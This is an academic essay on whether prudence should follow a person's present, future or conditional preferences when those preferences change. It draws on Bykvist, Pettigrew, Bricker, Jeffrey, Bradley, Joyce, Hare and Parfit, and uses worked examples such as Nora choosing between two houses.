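# Conditional preferences as a guide to prudence when a person's preferences change

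## Prudence when your preferences will change

In philosophy, prudence means choosing what is best for oneself over one's whole life. This good is called well-being, welfare, or prudential value. A life can be good in this sense without being good in others, such as morally. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, gives the example of Korva, a student who loves meat but has come to believe, correctly in the example, that buying it from factory farms is wrong. If she becomes vegetarian, she leads a morally better life, but she enjoys her meals less, sees less of her friends and family, and becomes less healthy. If she keeps eating meat, she feels good about herself and seldom thinks about the matter again. Continuing to eat meat is therefore the prudent choice, because it is better for Korva herself, even if it is morally worse.

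A person's prudence has to be judged by their own standard. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, imagines a man who wanted great wealth above all and got it through foresight and planning. An onlooker who despises riches and one who adores them will disagree about whether he had a good life. Bricker argues that they should still agree he had a prudent one, because that depends on what the man himself took to be good. Bricker also counts as prudent whatever would in fact turn out best for the person, whether or not she can know it. This sets aside ordinary uncertainty, so the remaining difficulty does not come from ignorance.

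A preference is a comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it. A person's preference set is all the preferences she has at one time or in one possible life, where a possible life is any course her life could take, including those she never lives. Many philosophers hold that a person's good depends on her preferences. On the simplest version of this view, one life is better for her than another if and only if she prefers it. This seems to respect Bricker's demand that the standard be her own, and it works well enough while her preferences stay the same.

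People often change their minds about what matters when they take up a career, have children, fall ill, emigrate, lose or find a religion, or get old. Heathwood recounts a case from the philosopher Richard Brandt. Someone has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party his entire life, but a week before the party his taste turns to easy listening. Which music is good for him? Brandt had once defended the view that a person's good lies in getting what she desires, but he later decided that this view had no satisfactory way of dealing with unstable desires.

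In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2022) points out that the problem affects not just pure desire theories but every theory on which attitudes make some difference to well-being, including mixed theories that also give weight to knowledge or artistic achievement. Suppose that two lives are equally worthwhile by those other measures and that preference breaks the tie. If the preference changes, the theory needs a rule for which preference counts. Counting only the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well doesn't help much, because those preferences still depend on her character, which also changes.

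### Changes that come anyway and changes that come with the choice

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a man called Erik whose pension scheme offers him an all-expenses-paid trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, if he lives that long, in return for paying in an extra £50 this month. He would enjoy the trip enormously now but probably won't at ninety. His present preference set ranks a day on the rides above a day without them, while the set he expects to have at ninety ranks it below. This is a preference reversal, in which two preference sets of the same person rank the same two options in opposite orders.

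Erik's tastes will change whether or not he accepts the offer. This is an independent change, meaning one that doesn't depend on which of the options now open to the person they choose. Old age is the obvious source, but a shift in the culture or a grave diagnosis can also cause one. Even a change that begins with somebody's decision can be independent, as when parents move a child to another country.

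In other cases they are decisive. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and a move to Sweden to become a professional folk fiddler. She will come to prefer whichever life she chooses, so the change in her preferences is choice-induced.

In his other example, a person considering marriage knows that if she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that her own falls short of them, and prefer being unmarried. If she stays unmarried, she will have laxer standards and prefer being married. Neither set of preferences is irrational on its own, but whichever life she chooses will give her preferences that make her wish for the other. Bykvist had already used this predicament in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) to ask what prudence requires when our actions shape our preferences.

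### The attitude grid

Bykvist lays such cases out in a grid. Each row gives the person's attitudes while living one of her possible lives, and each column stands for a life she is judging. A positive number means she favours the life in that column, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is neutral. Within a row, she prefers lives with larger numbers to lives with smaller ones.

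He idealises heavily to keep the grid small. He assumes that the attitudes concern each life as a whole rather than its parts, that they stay the same throughout, and that the lives are equally long. He also assumes that the attitudes pass whatever tests a sensible theory would set, such as being autonomous and concerned with the person's own life.

With Oxford as the first life and Sweden as the second, the career case can look like this:

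| Attitudes held while living as | Towards the philosopher's life | Towards the fiddler's life |
|---|---|---|
| Philosopher in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| Fiddler in Sweden | 6 | 8 |

The top row shows her preferences if she is in Oxford. She is neutral about the life she leads there (0) and dislikes the idea of the fiddler's life (−2), so she prefers to be where she is. The bottom row shows her preferences if she has gone to Sweden. There she likes both lives but likes fiddling more, so she again prefers to be where she is. Whichever career she picks, she will be glad she did not pick the other.

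The marriage case has the opposite pattern:

| Attitudes held while living as | Towards married life | Towards unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| Married | −2 | 0 |
| Unmarried | 8 | 6 |

In this case, she will prefer whichever life she doesn't choose. If she marries, she will dislike married life and feel neutral about unmarried life. If she stays unmarried, she will like both, but married life slightly more.

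The numbers contain more information than the preferences do. In Oxford the philosopher prefers a life that she does not favour, while unmarried life gets a favourable 6 from someone who would still rather be married. Bykvist's own theory uses this extra information by judging each life by the attitude the person has towards it while living it. But that requires comparing numbers in different rows, and so comparing how strongly one person would feel in two different lives. The reversals can be identified without that comparison, by checking which number is larger within each row.

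The grid also works for periods of a single life. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, fills it in for an example of Thomas Nagel's, in which a person favours adventure in youth and quiet in old age. The young self gives the adventurous period 10 and the quiet one −5, and the old self gives them −3 and 7. As in the career case, each self prefers its own period. But the table doesn't show that someone who has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age lives through both periods, so both rows describe attitudes she really has at some time. In the career case, nobody lives both as the Oxford philosopher and as the Swedish fiddler, so one of the rows describes only how she would have felt.

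### Why neither present nor future preferences will do

The most obvious rule for someone in any of these situations is to follow her current preferences. She knows them better than any others, and they are the ones that move her to act.

For Erik the rule looks silly. If he projects his present taste for roller coasters onto the trip, he will spend £50 on an outing he expects not to enjoy. Pettigrew illustrates the mistake with a joke. He told his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it, and his brother asked why he would want that, since he would then end up eating broccoli, which he hates. Pettigrew explains that his brother values the pleasure of eating throughout, and that only the food that gives him that pleasure would change. Erik, likewise, cares about bodily pleasure both now and at ninety.

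There may not be much of a conflict here. Moreno suggests that a young person who loves grapes, and knows she will dislike them when she is old, probably just wants some now and has no wish for her older self to eat them. If Erik's enthusiasm is of that sort, even his present attitudes, properly described, give him no reason to pay.

The choice between Oxford and Sweden is harder to explain away as a matter of taste, but present preferences are a poor guide there too. Suppose the philosopher leans towards Oxford today but would lose that preference if she moved to Sweden. It is unclear why it should determine how good the fiddler's life would be for her once she no longer had it. Bykvist (2018) raises this objection in the Swedish paper *Jagträd och välfärd* (roughly, "The tree of selves and welfare"). He also asks why, given that a person faces many moments of choice, the present one should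 have authority over her welfare rather than one ten years ago or one still to come. Tying well-being to preferences was attractive partly because the theory could adjust to the sort of person someone becomes, and a rule that considers only her present preferences loses this advantage.

So perhaps she should follow her future preferences instead. Erik can do that easily, because at ninety he will prefer a day without the rides whether or not he accepts the offer this month. He therefore has a single future ranking to consult, and it gives him a reason not to pay.

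Even with independent changes, however, it is not always clear that the later ranking should prevail. Pettigrew's Fernando can sign a binding agreement now to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He wants to sign, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. It was obvious that Erik should let his later self decide, but it is far from obvious that Fernando should. Bricker has a similar doubt about a man who achieves every goal of his youth and then, in old age, looks back on it all with disgust. The life was a success by his youthful goals but a waste by his later ones, and Bricker thinks neither judgment is acceptable by itself as a verdict on the whole life.

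The rule fails completely for choice-induced change, because there is no single set of future preferences to follow. If the philosopher goes to Oxford, she will prefer Oxford, and if she goes to Sweden, she will prefer Sweden. Either choice will be right by the rule, so the rule can't help her decide. The problem is worse for the person considering marriage, because she will prefer whichever option she rejects. Whether she marries or stays unmarried, the rule implies that she ought to have done the other. Bykvist observes that there is a right act in each case, but it is always the one she did not perform, and it would have been wrong if she had performed it.

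A weaker test would require only that a choice still look best to the person who made it. Both careers pass, so the test does not help the philosopher choose between them. Neither marrying nor staying single passes.

Bykvist also objects that the rule is circular as a guide to deliberation. To find out which option her future preferences favour, the philosopher would first have to know which option she is going to take. But if she believes that she will go to Oxford, the question whether to go is no longer open for her, and if she believes she won't, Oxford is no longer a serious possibility. Bricker had noticed this circularity in 1980, observing that a person cannot simply aim to do what her preferences over her whole life would rank highest, since her actions partly create those preferences.

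Both rules assume that each preference set gives one fixed ranking of the options, and then select which set's ranking counts. But a person can also have present attitudes about what should happen if her preferences change. Bykvist's 2018 paper deliberately sets these aside and counts only unconditional attitudes. On the conditional proposal, a person whose preferences may change should be guided by what she now wants to happen if she comes to have the new ones. Bricker's example is a diner who is ordering a huge meal and would like dessert afterwards. If she wants the dessert only on condition that she will still want it when it arrives, then she already prefers to go without it if she is too full to want it.

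## What a conditional preference is

A conditional preference is a person's present preference between two options, on the condition that she comes to have a certain preference set. In the first person, it has the form "Now, given that I come to have preference set R, I prefer x to y."

Suppose Nora is choosing between two houses to grow old in, one on a street full of bars and the other at the end of a quiet lane. She loves noise and company, and she would take the house among the bars if she were sure of staying that way. But several of her friends have come to prefer quiet as they got older, and she thinks she might too. Call her present set of preferences S and the quiet-loving set R. If Nora thinks today, while she still loves noise, "Given that I come to prefer quiet, I'd rather have the house on the lane", she has a conditional preference for that house given R.

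Her attitude compares living on the lane with living among the bars, when she has preference set R in both situations. Each situation is an option-preference pair, which is an option together with the preference set the person has when she lives with it. Two houses and two preference sets make four pairs, and Nora can rank all four from her present point of view. She might put the bars with her present tastes first, then the lane with a taste for quiet, then the lane with her present tastes. The bars with a taste for quiet would come last, because the noise would make her miserable every night.

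So Nora prefers the bars given S and the lane given R. These two conditional preferences are consistent, because they are about different pairs and both fit into one ranking that she has at one time. They would conflict if they were about the same pair, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is part of the meaning of strict preference that nobody who prefers A to B also prefers B to A.

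Nora's conditional preference given R is deferential, because it ranks the houses as R does. The definition also allows conditional preferences that aren't deferential. Her brother, who loves noise too, might see a taste for quiet as a kind of surrender, and prefer to live among the bars even given that he acquires that taste.

Nora might also have no conditional preference at all. The encyclopedia distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that reflection would fill in exactly one way, gaps that the person could fill in several ways, and gaps that the person cannot fill because the alternatives are too different to compare. If Nora has never imagined herself wanting quiet, she could have any of these kinds of gap.

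### Attitudes that resemble it

Nora's conditional preference concerns where she should live if she comes to prefer quiet. It is easy to confuse with a desire for the statement "if Nora comes to prefer quiet, she lives in a quiet house" to be true. On the simplest reading in logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so this one is false only if Nora comes to prefer quiet and lives among the bars. She could make it true by going out every night to keep her taste for noise alive, but that would not help settle where she should live if her tastes did change.

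She could even want the statement to be true while having the opposite conditional preference. Her brother thinks that coming to love quiet would be a disaster, and that living on the lane would make it worse. He can still be glad to learn that the if-then statement is true of him, because that rules out one of the two ways the disaster could happen.

Philosophers have proposed other readings of "if" that may work better, but attitudes to if-then statements have complications of their own. Stefánsson (2016) argues in *Desirability of Conditionals* that the desirability of a counterfactual (a statement about what would have happened if things had been different) cannot be reduced to the desirability of statements about what actually happens.

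Nora's conditional preference is an attitude she has today. Confusing it with the preference she would have if R were hers is another mistake. She would then prefer the quiet house, which follows from what R is, but she could lack the conditional preference even if this prediction were certain. Her brother, for example, can accept the same prediction about himself while wanting to live among the bars regardless.

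The decision theorist Richard Bradley (1999) makes the same distinction in *Conditional desirability*. He writes that a conditional attitude is the part of a person's current attitudes that comes from the consideration she gives to the possibility that the condition is true, not the attitude she is disposed to acquire on learning that the condition holds.

A conditional preference is easily confused with the preference a person would have if the condition came true. In a later book, *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley says he would prefer it to be the case that, if a bully confronted him, he would act bravely, but he predicts that if a bully did confront him he would prefer to run. He offers the first as a preference about an if-then statement and the second as a conditional preference. But the second, as worded, predicts the attitude he would acquire when the bully arrived. By the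 standard of his 1999 paper, he has a conditional preference for running only if, while safe at home, he already prefers running given that there is a bully.

The same distinction separates conditional preferences from the numbers in Bykvist's attitude grid, which represent how a person would feel while living each life. In the row for Nora's life with a taste for quiet, the lane would score higher than the bars, and the same would be true in her brother's row. But Nora and her brother now want different things for someone with those attitudes, and the grid can't represent that difference.

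Nora may also have a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. She might dread growing fond of quiet because she thinks it would make her dull, or look forward to it because her present life exhausts her. Either feeling is compatible with preferring the lane given that the change happens. Her conditional preference is between the two houses, with R held fixed, while her second-order preference is between having R and having S.

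In the post *Desires with Presuppositions*, Chappell (2008) points out that someone who wants one thing given another need not want the condition to hold. If she did, she might as well simply want both. A reader's comment on the post gives the example of a person who prefers a quick death to a slow one, given a painful fatal disease, without wanting to die or to have the disease.

### Desires that depend on their own persistence

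Derek Parfit described some desires as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". Someone who wants to go swimming when the moon rises usually wants to only if she still feels like it then. Parfit contrasted such desires with a wish that another person's life go well, a wish that one's estate go to charity, and a child's desire to become a poet.

Ashley Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, suggests explaining the contrast through reasons for action. If the swimmer loses interest before moonrise, her earlier desire gives neither her nor anyone else a reason to make sure that she swims. A desire that doesn't depend on its own persistence can still give a reason after it has gone. If Alice wanted a certain David Bowie song at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it, even though Alice no longer wants anything. It isn't enough to say that the swimmer wants the swim only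 as long as she still has the desire, because, as Shaw points out, this is trivially true of everything anyone desires.

Nora's love of the bars may be like the wish for a moonlit swim; she may want to live among them only for as long as she enjoys them. If so, her old desire would give her no reason to stay there once she had come to prefer quiet. But it wouldn't follow that she prefers the lane, since she could let the old desire lapse and still be indifferent, today, between the two houses given R.

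Her conditional preference also cannot be a desire for quiet that depends on its own persistence, because she does not yet desire quiet. Bricker's diner has both a desire for dessert that depends on its own persistence and a conditional preference for going without dessert if she is full.

### When the condition fails

Philosophers usually treat a desire as a relation between a person and a single proposition, satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it isn't. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley (not the decision theorist mentioned above) argued in 2008 that this cannot be right for desires that are conditional on their own persistence.

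Shaw reconstructs McDaniel and Bradley's argument with a man called Tom, who wants to eat but then loses his appetite. On the usual view, his desire to eat is satisfied if he eats anyway, so as not to offend his host, and frustrated if he goes to bed without eating. McDaniel and Bradley think both conclusions are plainly wrong.

They concluded that a desire can be cancelled as well as satisfied or frustrated. On their account, a desire relates a person to two propositions. Its object is what she wants, and its condition is what must be true for the desire to be either satisfied or frustrated. If the condition is false, the desire is cancelled, much as a conditional bet is called off, with no winner or loser, when its condition isn't met. Ordinary desires also have a condition, but one that is true whatever happens.

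In Nora's case, the object of the conditional preference is living on the lane, and the condition is that she has come to prefer quiet. This preference is frustrated if she comes to prefer quiet but is stuck among the bars, but not if she never comes to prefer quiet and spends her old age happily there.

Chappell thinks desires are easily mistaken for conditional ones. If someone wants tea provided that there is sugar, and the sugar has run out, her desire isn't cancelled, because she wanted tea with sugar and hasn't got it. Chappell's test is whether going without is in some way bad from the person's own perspective. It is for the tea drinker, but not for someone who wanted an ice cream later if she still felt like one and then didn't. McDaniel and Bradley had also suggested that a wish for somebody to be happy is conditional on his happiness not costing a billion lives. Chappell replied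 that such a wish is merely outweighed, because a person who chose to save the billion would still be sorry that he was unhappy. Ben Bradley agreed in the comments that this was the better description.

The same exchange shows how a conditional desire differs from a conditional preference. Suppose you are going to crave chocolate whatever you do. You may well prefer craving it and eating some to craving it and going without. It doesn't follow that you desire chocolate, even conditionally. McDaniel and Bradley accept that a conditional desire implies such a preference, but that the preference doesn't imply the desire. When Chappell asked what more a desire needs, Ben Bradley answered that it needs something "warmer", with more pull, like an urge. Nora's conditional preference doesn't need this warmth. An evening on the lane may not appeal to her today, but she can still rank it above an evening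 among the bars on the condition that she has come to prefer quiet.

Shaw thinks the puzzle about Tom comes from an ambiguity in the word "satisfied", which can mean at least three things when applied to a desire. It can mean that what the person wanted has come true. It can mean that his mental state of desiring has a true content, as a true belief does. Or it can mean that this state has ended in its normal way, as hunger ends when a person eats until he is full. The last sense differs from the others, because a pill that erased Tom's appetite would end his hunger without satisfying it, while a man with an insatiable appetite can keep eating without his hunger ending.

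Separating these senses removes the contradiction. When Tom eats to please his host, what he earlier wanted comes true, so in that sense his desire can be called satisfied. But his hunger had already gone before he ate, so it didn't end in the normal way, and in that sense the desire was not satisfied. To refute the usual view, McDaniel and Bradley would need a single sense in which the desire both is and isn't satisfied. Shaw argues that there isn't one, and treats the case where Tom goes to bed the same way. There, what Tom wanted didn't come true and his hunger didn't end normally, so the desire can be called frustrated if the word just means "not satisfied".

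Shaw doesn't support the usual view or claim to have shown that cancelled desires are impossible. McDaniel and Bradley's theory may be justified by the other puzzles it solves. But it needs a further complication if Tom's desire is conditional on his still having that very desire, because the condition then refers to a desire that is itself conditional.

The dispute matters less to questions about prudence than one might expect. Both sides can agree that the appetite Tom has lost gives him no reason to eat. Nora's conditional preference is a ranking of two option-preference pairs, both of which she can consider today, so it doesn't depend on a theory of cancelled desires.

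Elizabeth Harman raises a different doubt, suggesting that many desires that sound conditional are really unconditional, and that the people who have them haven't thought them through. A child might say that she wants to be a firefighter when she grows up. We naturally assume she means if she still wants to be one, but she took it for granted that her wish would last, so she never made it depend on anything.

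One reason to treat a girl's wish to become a firefighter as conditional is that this explains why she is no worse off for becoming an accountant if she has lost all interest in fighting fires by the time she grows up. Someone who agrees with Harman would need another explanation, perhaps that a desire doesn't count towards a person's good if it would not have survived reflection.

If we ask the child whether she wants to be a firefighter even if she grows up to hate it, she will probably say no. Her answer doesn't show that her preference was conditional all along, because the question may have made her think this through for the first time. Nora's case is clearer because she has already imagined preferring quiet and formed a view about it. If she had said only that she wanted to live among the bars for the rest of her life, Harman's reading would be a serious possibility.

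### Measuring conditional preferences

Decision theorists have a way of stating all this with numbers. It goes back to Richard Jeffrey, who measured the desirability of a proposition by how good the news of its truth would be. As Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, explains, Jeffrey treated this as an average over the different ways in which the proposition could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For two propositions A and B that cannot both be true:

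V(A or B) = V(A) × P(A given A or B) + V(B) × P(B given A or B)

Here V stands for desirability and P for probability. Jeffrey also assigned a desirability of zero to any tautology, a statement that must be true, because nobody can be pleased or disappointed to hear that it will either rain or not rain. Positive numbers then stand for news that is better than what the person already expects, and negative numbers for news that is worse.

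Suppose Nora thinks there is a one in five chance that she will come to prefer quiet. She hasn't decided on a house yet, and considers herself equally likely to end up in either, whatever happens to her tastes. Her present desirabilities for the four option-preference pairs might be these:

| | With her present tastes (S) | With a taste for quiet (R) |
|---|---|---|
| House among the bars | 7 | −14 |
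| House on the lane | −3 | −2 |

The four numbers average zero when weighted by their probabilities, as Jeffrey's rule requires. Given Nora's uncertainty, the value of the house among the bars is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−14) = 2.8, and the value of the house on the lane is −2.8. So she prefers the house among the bars overall.

Her preference given R depends only on the right-hand column. She prefers the lane to the bars given R because V(lane and R) is greater than V(bars and R) (−2 versus −14). In Jeffrey's framework, a conditional preference is just a preference between two such combinations, so it is not a new kind of attitude.

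Schwarz calls a person's desirabilities for completely specific possible worlds her basic values. When a person supposes that something is true, she sets aside the worlds where it is false and adjusts her probabilities, but in Jeffrey's framework she can keep her basic values. So when Nora supposes that she has R, she judges a life with R by the values she has today, whereas actually acquiring R would change her basic values. The −14 therefore measures how bad Nora now thinks it would be to live among the bars while wanting quiet. She might mind it more or less than that at the time.

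Richard Bradley goes a step further and measures how much an option contributes once the condition is taken for granted. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, defines the desirability of x given R as:

V(x given R) = V(x and R) − V(R) + V(tautology)

Because he too sets the desirability of a tautology at zero, the last term drops out, which leaves:

V(x given R) = V(x and R) − V(R)

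V(x and R) is the desirability of Nora having option x and having come to prefer quiet. V(R) is the desirability of coming to prefer quiet when she doesn't yet know which house she will have. Subtracting V(R) from V(x and R) leaves the difference that the option makes. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, gives the example of getting wet in the rain. The desirability of getting wet, given that it will rain, measures how much better or worse getting wet makes things when it rains. It doesn't measure whether the rain itself is welcome.

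For Nora, V(R) is −8, the average of −2 and −14, because she would be equally likely to be in either house. The desirability of the lane given R is −2 − (−8) = 6, and that of the bars given R is −14 − (−8) = −6. Growing fond of quiet is bad news for her, but the quiet house still gets a positive number because it is the better of the two houses if that happens.

These two numbers depend partly on what she expects. If she were almost certain that she would live on the lane if she preferred quiet, the news of R would be nearly the same as the news of R and the lane together. The lane given R would then score close to 0 and the bars close to −12. The lane would still score 12 more than the bars.

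Wanting an if-then statement to be true is a different attitude from having a conditional preference, and the difference can be illustrated with the same numbers. In Bradley's 2006 theory, the desirability of "if R, then x" is the desirability of x given R multiplied by the probability of R. For "if I come to prefer quiet, I live on the lane", that is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. If Nora thought she had only a one in fifty chance of coming to prefer quiet, the desirability would fall to 0.12. Her conditional preference would be just as strong, but she would hardly care whether the if-then statement was true, because she wouldn't expect its condition to be met.

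Bradley's "if" differs from the simple "if" of logic, which gives stranger results. Under the simple "if", the statement "if I come to prefer quiet, I live on the lane" rules out only one pair, the bars with R, which Nora values at −14. Removing that pair raises the average from 0 to about 1.6. But "if I come to prefer quiet, I live among the bars" rules out the lane with R, which she values at −2, and removing that pair also raises the average, to about 0.2. Both statements would be good news for her, although they would put her in different houses. In Bradley's theory, by contrast, the second statement has a desirability of −1.2.

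### Joyce's objection

Bradley's formula has a consequence that some people find odd. If x is R itself, the formula gives V(R) − V(R), which is zero. So however much Nora dreads coming to prefer quiet, the desirability of that change, given that it happens, is zero. Bradley and Orri Stefánsson accept consequences of this kind. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016), they argue that David Lewis's famous argument about desire and belief relies on a false assumption, known as Invariance. This is the assumption that a proposition is exactly as desirable on the supposition that it is true as it is without that supposition.

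The decision theorist James Joyce disagrees. He thinks people can sensibly regard something as good or bad while supposing that it will happen. He measures the desirability of x under the supposition of R as the desirability of x and R both being true. He subtracts nothing, so Nora's houses keep their scores of −2 and −14. Bradley calls this an absolute measure and his own a relative one. He finds it odd that Joyce combines an absolute measure of desirability with ordinary conditional probability, which is relative.

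Joyce's main argument is that choosing involves comparisons across suppositions, and that an absolute measure makes sense of them. In his example, you are choosing between birdwatching and surfing, and you don't know whether your friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce says you need to compare how desirable it is that your friend brings binoculars, supposing you go birdwatching, with how desirable that is, supposing you go surfing.

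Bradley replies that you don't need this comparison. To evaluate birdwatching, you weight the desirability of birdwatching with binoculars and of birdwatching with a wetsuit by how probable each is if you go birdwatching, then add the results. You do the same for surfing and choose the activity with the larger total. You value all four outcomes from the perspective you have now, before supposing anything. Bradley therefore has you compare two situations from one perspective, whereas Joyce has you evaluate the status quo from two perspectives.

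In his earlier book, Bradley objected to basing decision theory on comparisons such as "B given A is better than D given C". He argued that the conditions A and C set up two standpoints, and that nobody can make one evaluation from both at once. In the 2022 paper he grants Joyce that people can make such comparisons by working out the two conditional desirabilities and comparing them. He still denies that a theory can start from these comparisons, because he doesn't see how anyone could make them without already having at least rough numbers for the desirabilities.

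Schwarz thinks there is little to argue about between the two measures, because they differ only in where they put zero. Different ways of thinking about desirability favour different zero points. Suppose A and B are independent and each is worth $5 to you. If B is already settled, you would pay $5 for A, not $10, which fits Bradley's formula. But if you ask how happy you would be to learn that A is true, supposing B is too, the answer plausibly reflects the value of having both, which fits the absolute measure.

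For a single conditional preference, the choice of measure makes no difference. Bradley subtracts V(R) from the value of both houses, so the lane beats the bars by 12 given R, whichever measure Nora uses. The measures can disagree when she compares different houses under different preference sets. In absolute terms, the bars with her present tastes score 7 and the lane with a taste for quiet scores −2. On Bradley's measure, the bars given S score 5, because V(S) is 2, and the lane given R scores 6. This will matter if Nora's tastes depend on which house she buys.

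## Should you want for your changed self what that self will want?

Nora prefers the lane given a taste for quiet, so her conditional preference defers to what her changed self would want. Her brother prefers the bars given the same taste, even though his changed self would not. Both attitudes are consistent, but one of them may still be a mistake. If reason requires everyone's conditional preferences to be deferential, the brother is mistaken, and a person could work out their conditional preferences just by checking what the preferences named in the condition favour.

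The best-known argument for such a requirement comes from *Moral Thinking* (1981) by the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare.

### Hare's argument

Hare wanted to show that anyone who fully understood everyone's preferences, and made the same judgement whichever position she imagined herself in, would become a utilitarian. But his argument relies on a claim about a single person, and that claim applies equally to her own future.

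Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, quotes two sentences that Hare connects. In Nora's case, the first is that if she came to like quiet, she would prefer with a certain strength to live on the lane. The second is that she now prefers, with the same strength, to live on the lane if she came to like quiet. Hare claims that Nora cannot know the first, and know what it would be like, unless the second is true. Hare's wording of the second could also describe a wish for an if-then statement to be true, but Rønnow-Rasmussen reads it as a person's present preference about a hypothetical situation.

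Hare's first premise is that knowing what a situation would be like for someone includes knowing what it is like to have her preferences. He doesn't think imagination can supply this knowledge, since people often imagine feelings that nobody has. Nora has to rely on her memory of similar experiences and on what her older friends tell her. Imagination only helps her picture what she has learned.

His second premise concerns suffering, which he distinguishes from pain. A person may not mind a slight pain, but to suffer is partly to want the suffering to stop. So anyone who accurately pictures a person's suffering also pictures that person's desire for it to end.

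The third premise is about the word "I". Hare thinks it ascribes no particular character to anyone, which is why Nora can think of a woman with quite different tastes as herself. But he also thinks the word is partly prescriptive: to call someone "I" is to take her side. If asked how he felt about being put in the place of someone being maltreated, with that person's preferences, he would reply that he already shares that person's aversion to the maltreatment, since that person would be him.

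Hare concludes that if a person fully knows what she would prefer in some situation, she must now have a preference about that situation with the same direction and strength. Allan Gibbard named this principle conditional reflection in 1988. *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (Daskal 2019) cites Hare's remark that Gibbard, unlike many writers, "gets me right" about his argument. Hare considered the principle a conceptual truth that follows from the meanings of words such as "know" and "I". If he was right, Nora's brother has either failed to grasp what he would want or already shares the wish without admitting it.

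The argument is most convincing for suffering. If a man says he knows exactly how much he will suffer at the dentist's tomorrow, yet has no aversion to it, he probably hasn't taken it in. But many preferences are not like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* points out that a desire can be a disposition that shows in how a person thinks and acts, without her feeling anything. A preference for leaving one's money to one's children may be like that for years. Someone could know all about such a preference and have no experience to picture, so the argument from suffering doesn't apply to it.

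The premise about "I" is also doubtful. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that its use of "prescriptive" is inconsistent with Hare's earlier work. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare called moral judgements prescriptive because they entail imperatives, so that nobody can sincerely accept such a judgement without being ready to act on it. It's hard to see which imperative the word "I" could entail.

### Tastes

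Conditional reflection gives the right result for tastes. Pettigrew's brother, who refused to learn to like broccoli, judged the prospect of eating it and liking it by the disgust he would feel if he ate some today. He ought to prefer eating broccoli, given that he likes it.

Pettigrew gives a similar example about ice cream. On Monday, a friend offers to bring him a tub on Friday, either lemon sorbet or dark chocolate. He prefers lemon at the start of the week and chocolate at the end, so he should ask for chocolate, even though he would rather have lemon when asked. He compares this to a case in which £10 is worth more than $10 on Monday but will be worth less by Friday. Someone who wants pounds on Monday and dollars on Friday hasn't changed his values, because he wants purchasing power on both days.

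This explanation supports deference, but for a different reason from Hare's. The person who orders chocolate already wants the pleasure of eating, and he can tell from his Friday preference which flavour will provide it. He doesn't need a special theory of "know" or "I" to see that he should defer. The explanation also suggests that deference might not be appropriate when the person has no constant aim that both sets of preferences serve.

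Pettigrew finds it hard to identify a constant aim when values change. His example is Aneri, who could work in conservation or join the police, where she would come to value conformity much more. Perhaps her constant aim is to get whatever she endorses at the time, but people don't always care about that. In another example, Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While she works on it she will badly want to have written one, but other writers have told her that this desire fades once the book is finished. Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to write it.

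He uses Chinara's case to argue against a theory that adds up how well each moment of a life satisfies the preferences held at that moment. But her case also counts against conditional reflection, which requires her to care about having the finished book no more than she will care once it is finished. If she cared no more than that now, she would have little reason to begin.

### Ideals

Hare's principle is weakest when applied to ideals. An ideal is a preference that a person wants followed even if she stops having it, whereas she wants a wish to swim at moonrise followed only if she still has it then. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if he becomes dishonest and lazy. By the principle, if he fully knows that he would then want to cheat whenever it benefited him, he must already want, just as strongly, to cheat in that situation, but in fact he wants not to cheat.

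Bykvist also describes two attitudes to marriage. Many people want to be married only if they would still favour it once they were. Others hold marriage sacred, and think its value doesn't depend on whether the couple favour it. Suppose two men, one of each kind, both know that they would tire of marriage. Given that they tire of it, the first now prefers to be single and the second prefers to be married. They agree about how they would feel, so their conditional preferences need not differ because of what they know.

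Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a more elaborate case. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to.

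Whether she should hold him to it is a separate question. His conditional preference is clear. He now wants the land to go to the peasants even if he later comes to prefer keeping it. He takes the precaution because he understands so well what his older self might want, so he does not seem to have overlooked anything about that man.

If conditional reflection were a conceptual truth, the nobleman's request would make no more sense than a claim to be a married bachelor. Yet his wife understands it easily. Hare could answer that the nobleman doesn't really know his later preferences in the sense that moral thinking demands, which is the only sense the principle is meant to cover. But if knowing a preference in this sense requires sharing it, the principle is true by definition, and we would need some other reason to think that the nobleman, who can already predict what he will feel and do,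 ought to have this kind of knowledge.

Hare could also deny that the older landowner is the same man. Parfit's nobleman tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If this were true, the case would fall outside the principle, which covers only situations that a person regards as her own. But Bykvist regards the future in which he becomes dishonest as his own, and he wants to be honest in it.

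### Weighing instead of deferring

Hare's principle can also be read more weakly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes identifying with someone's preferences to mean wanting them satisfied, other things being equal. On this reading, the nobleman acquires some desire to keep the land if he later wants to, but he can still have a stronger desire for the peasants to get it even then.

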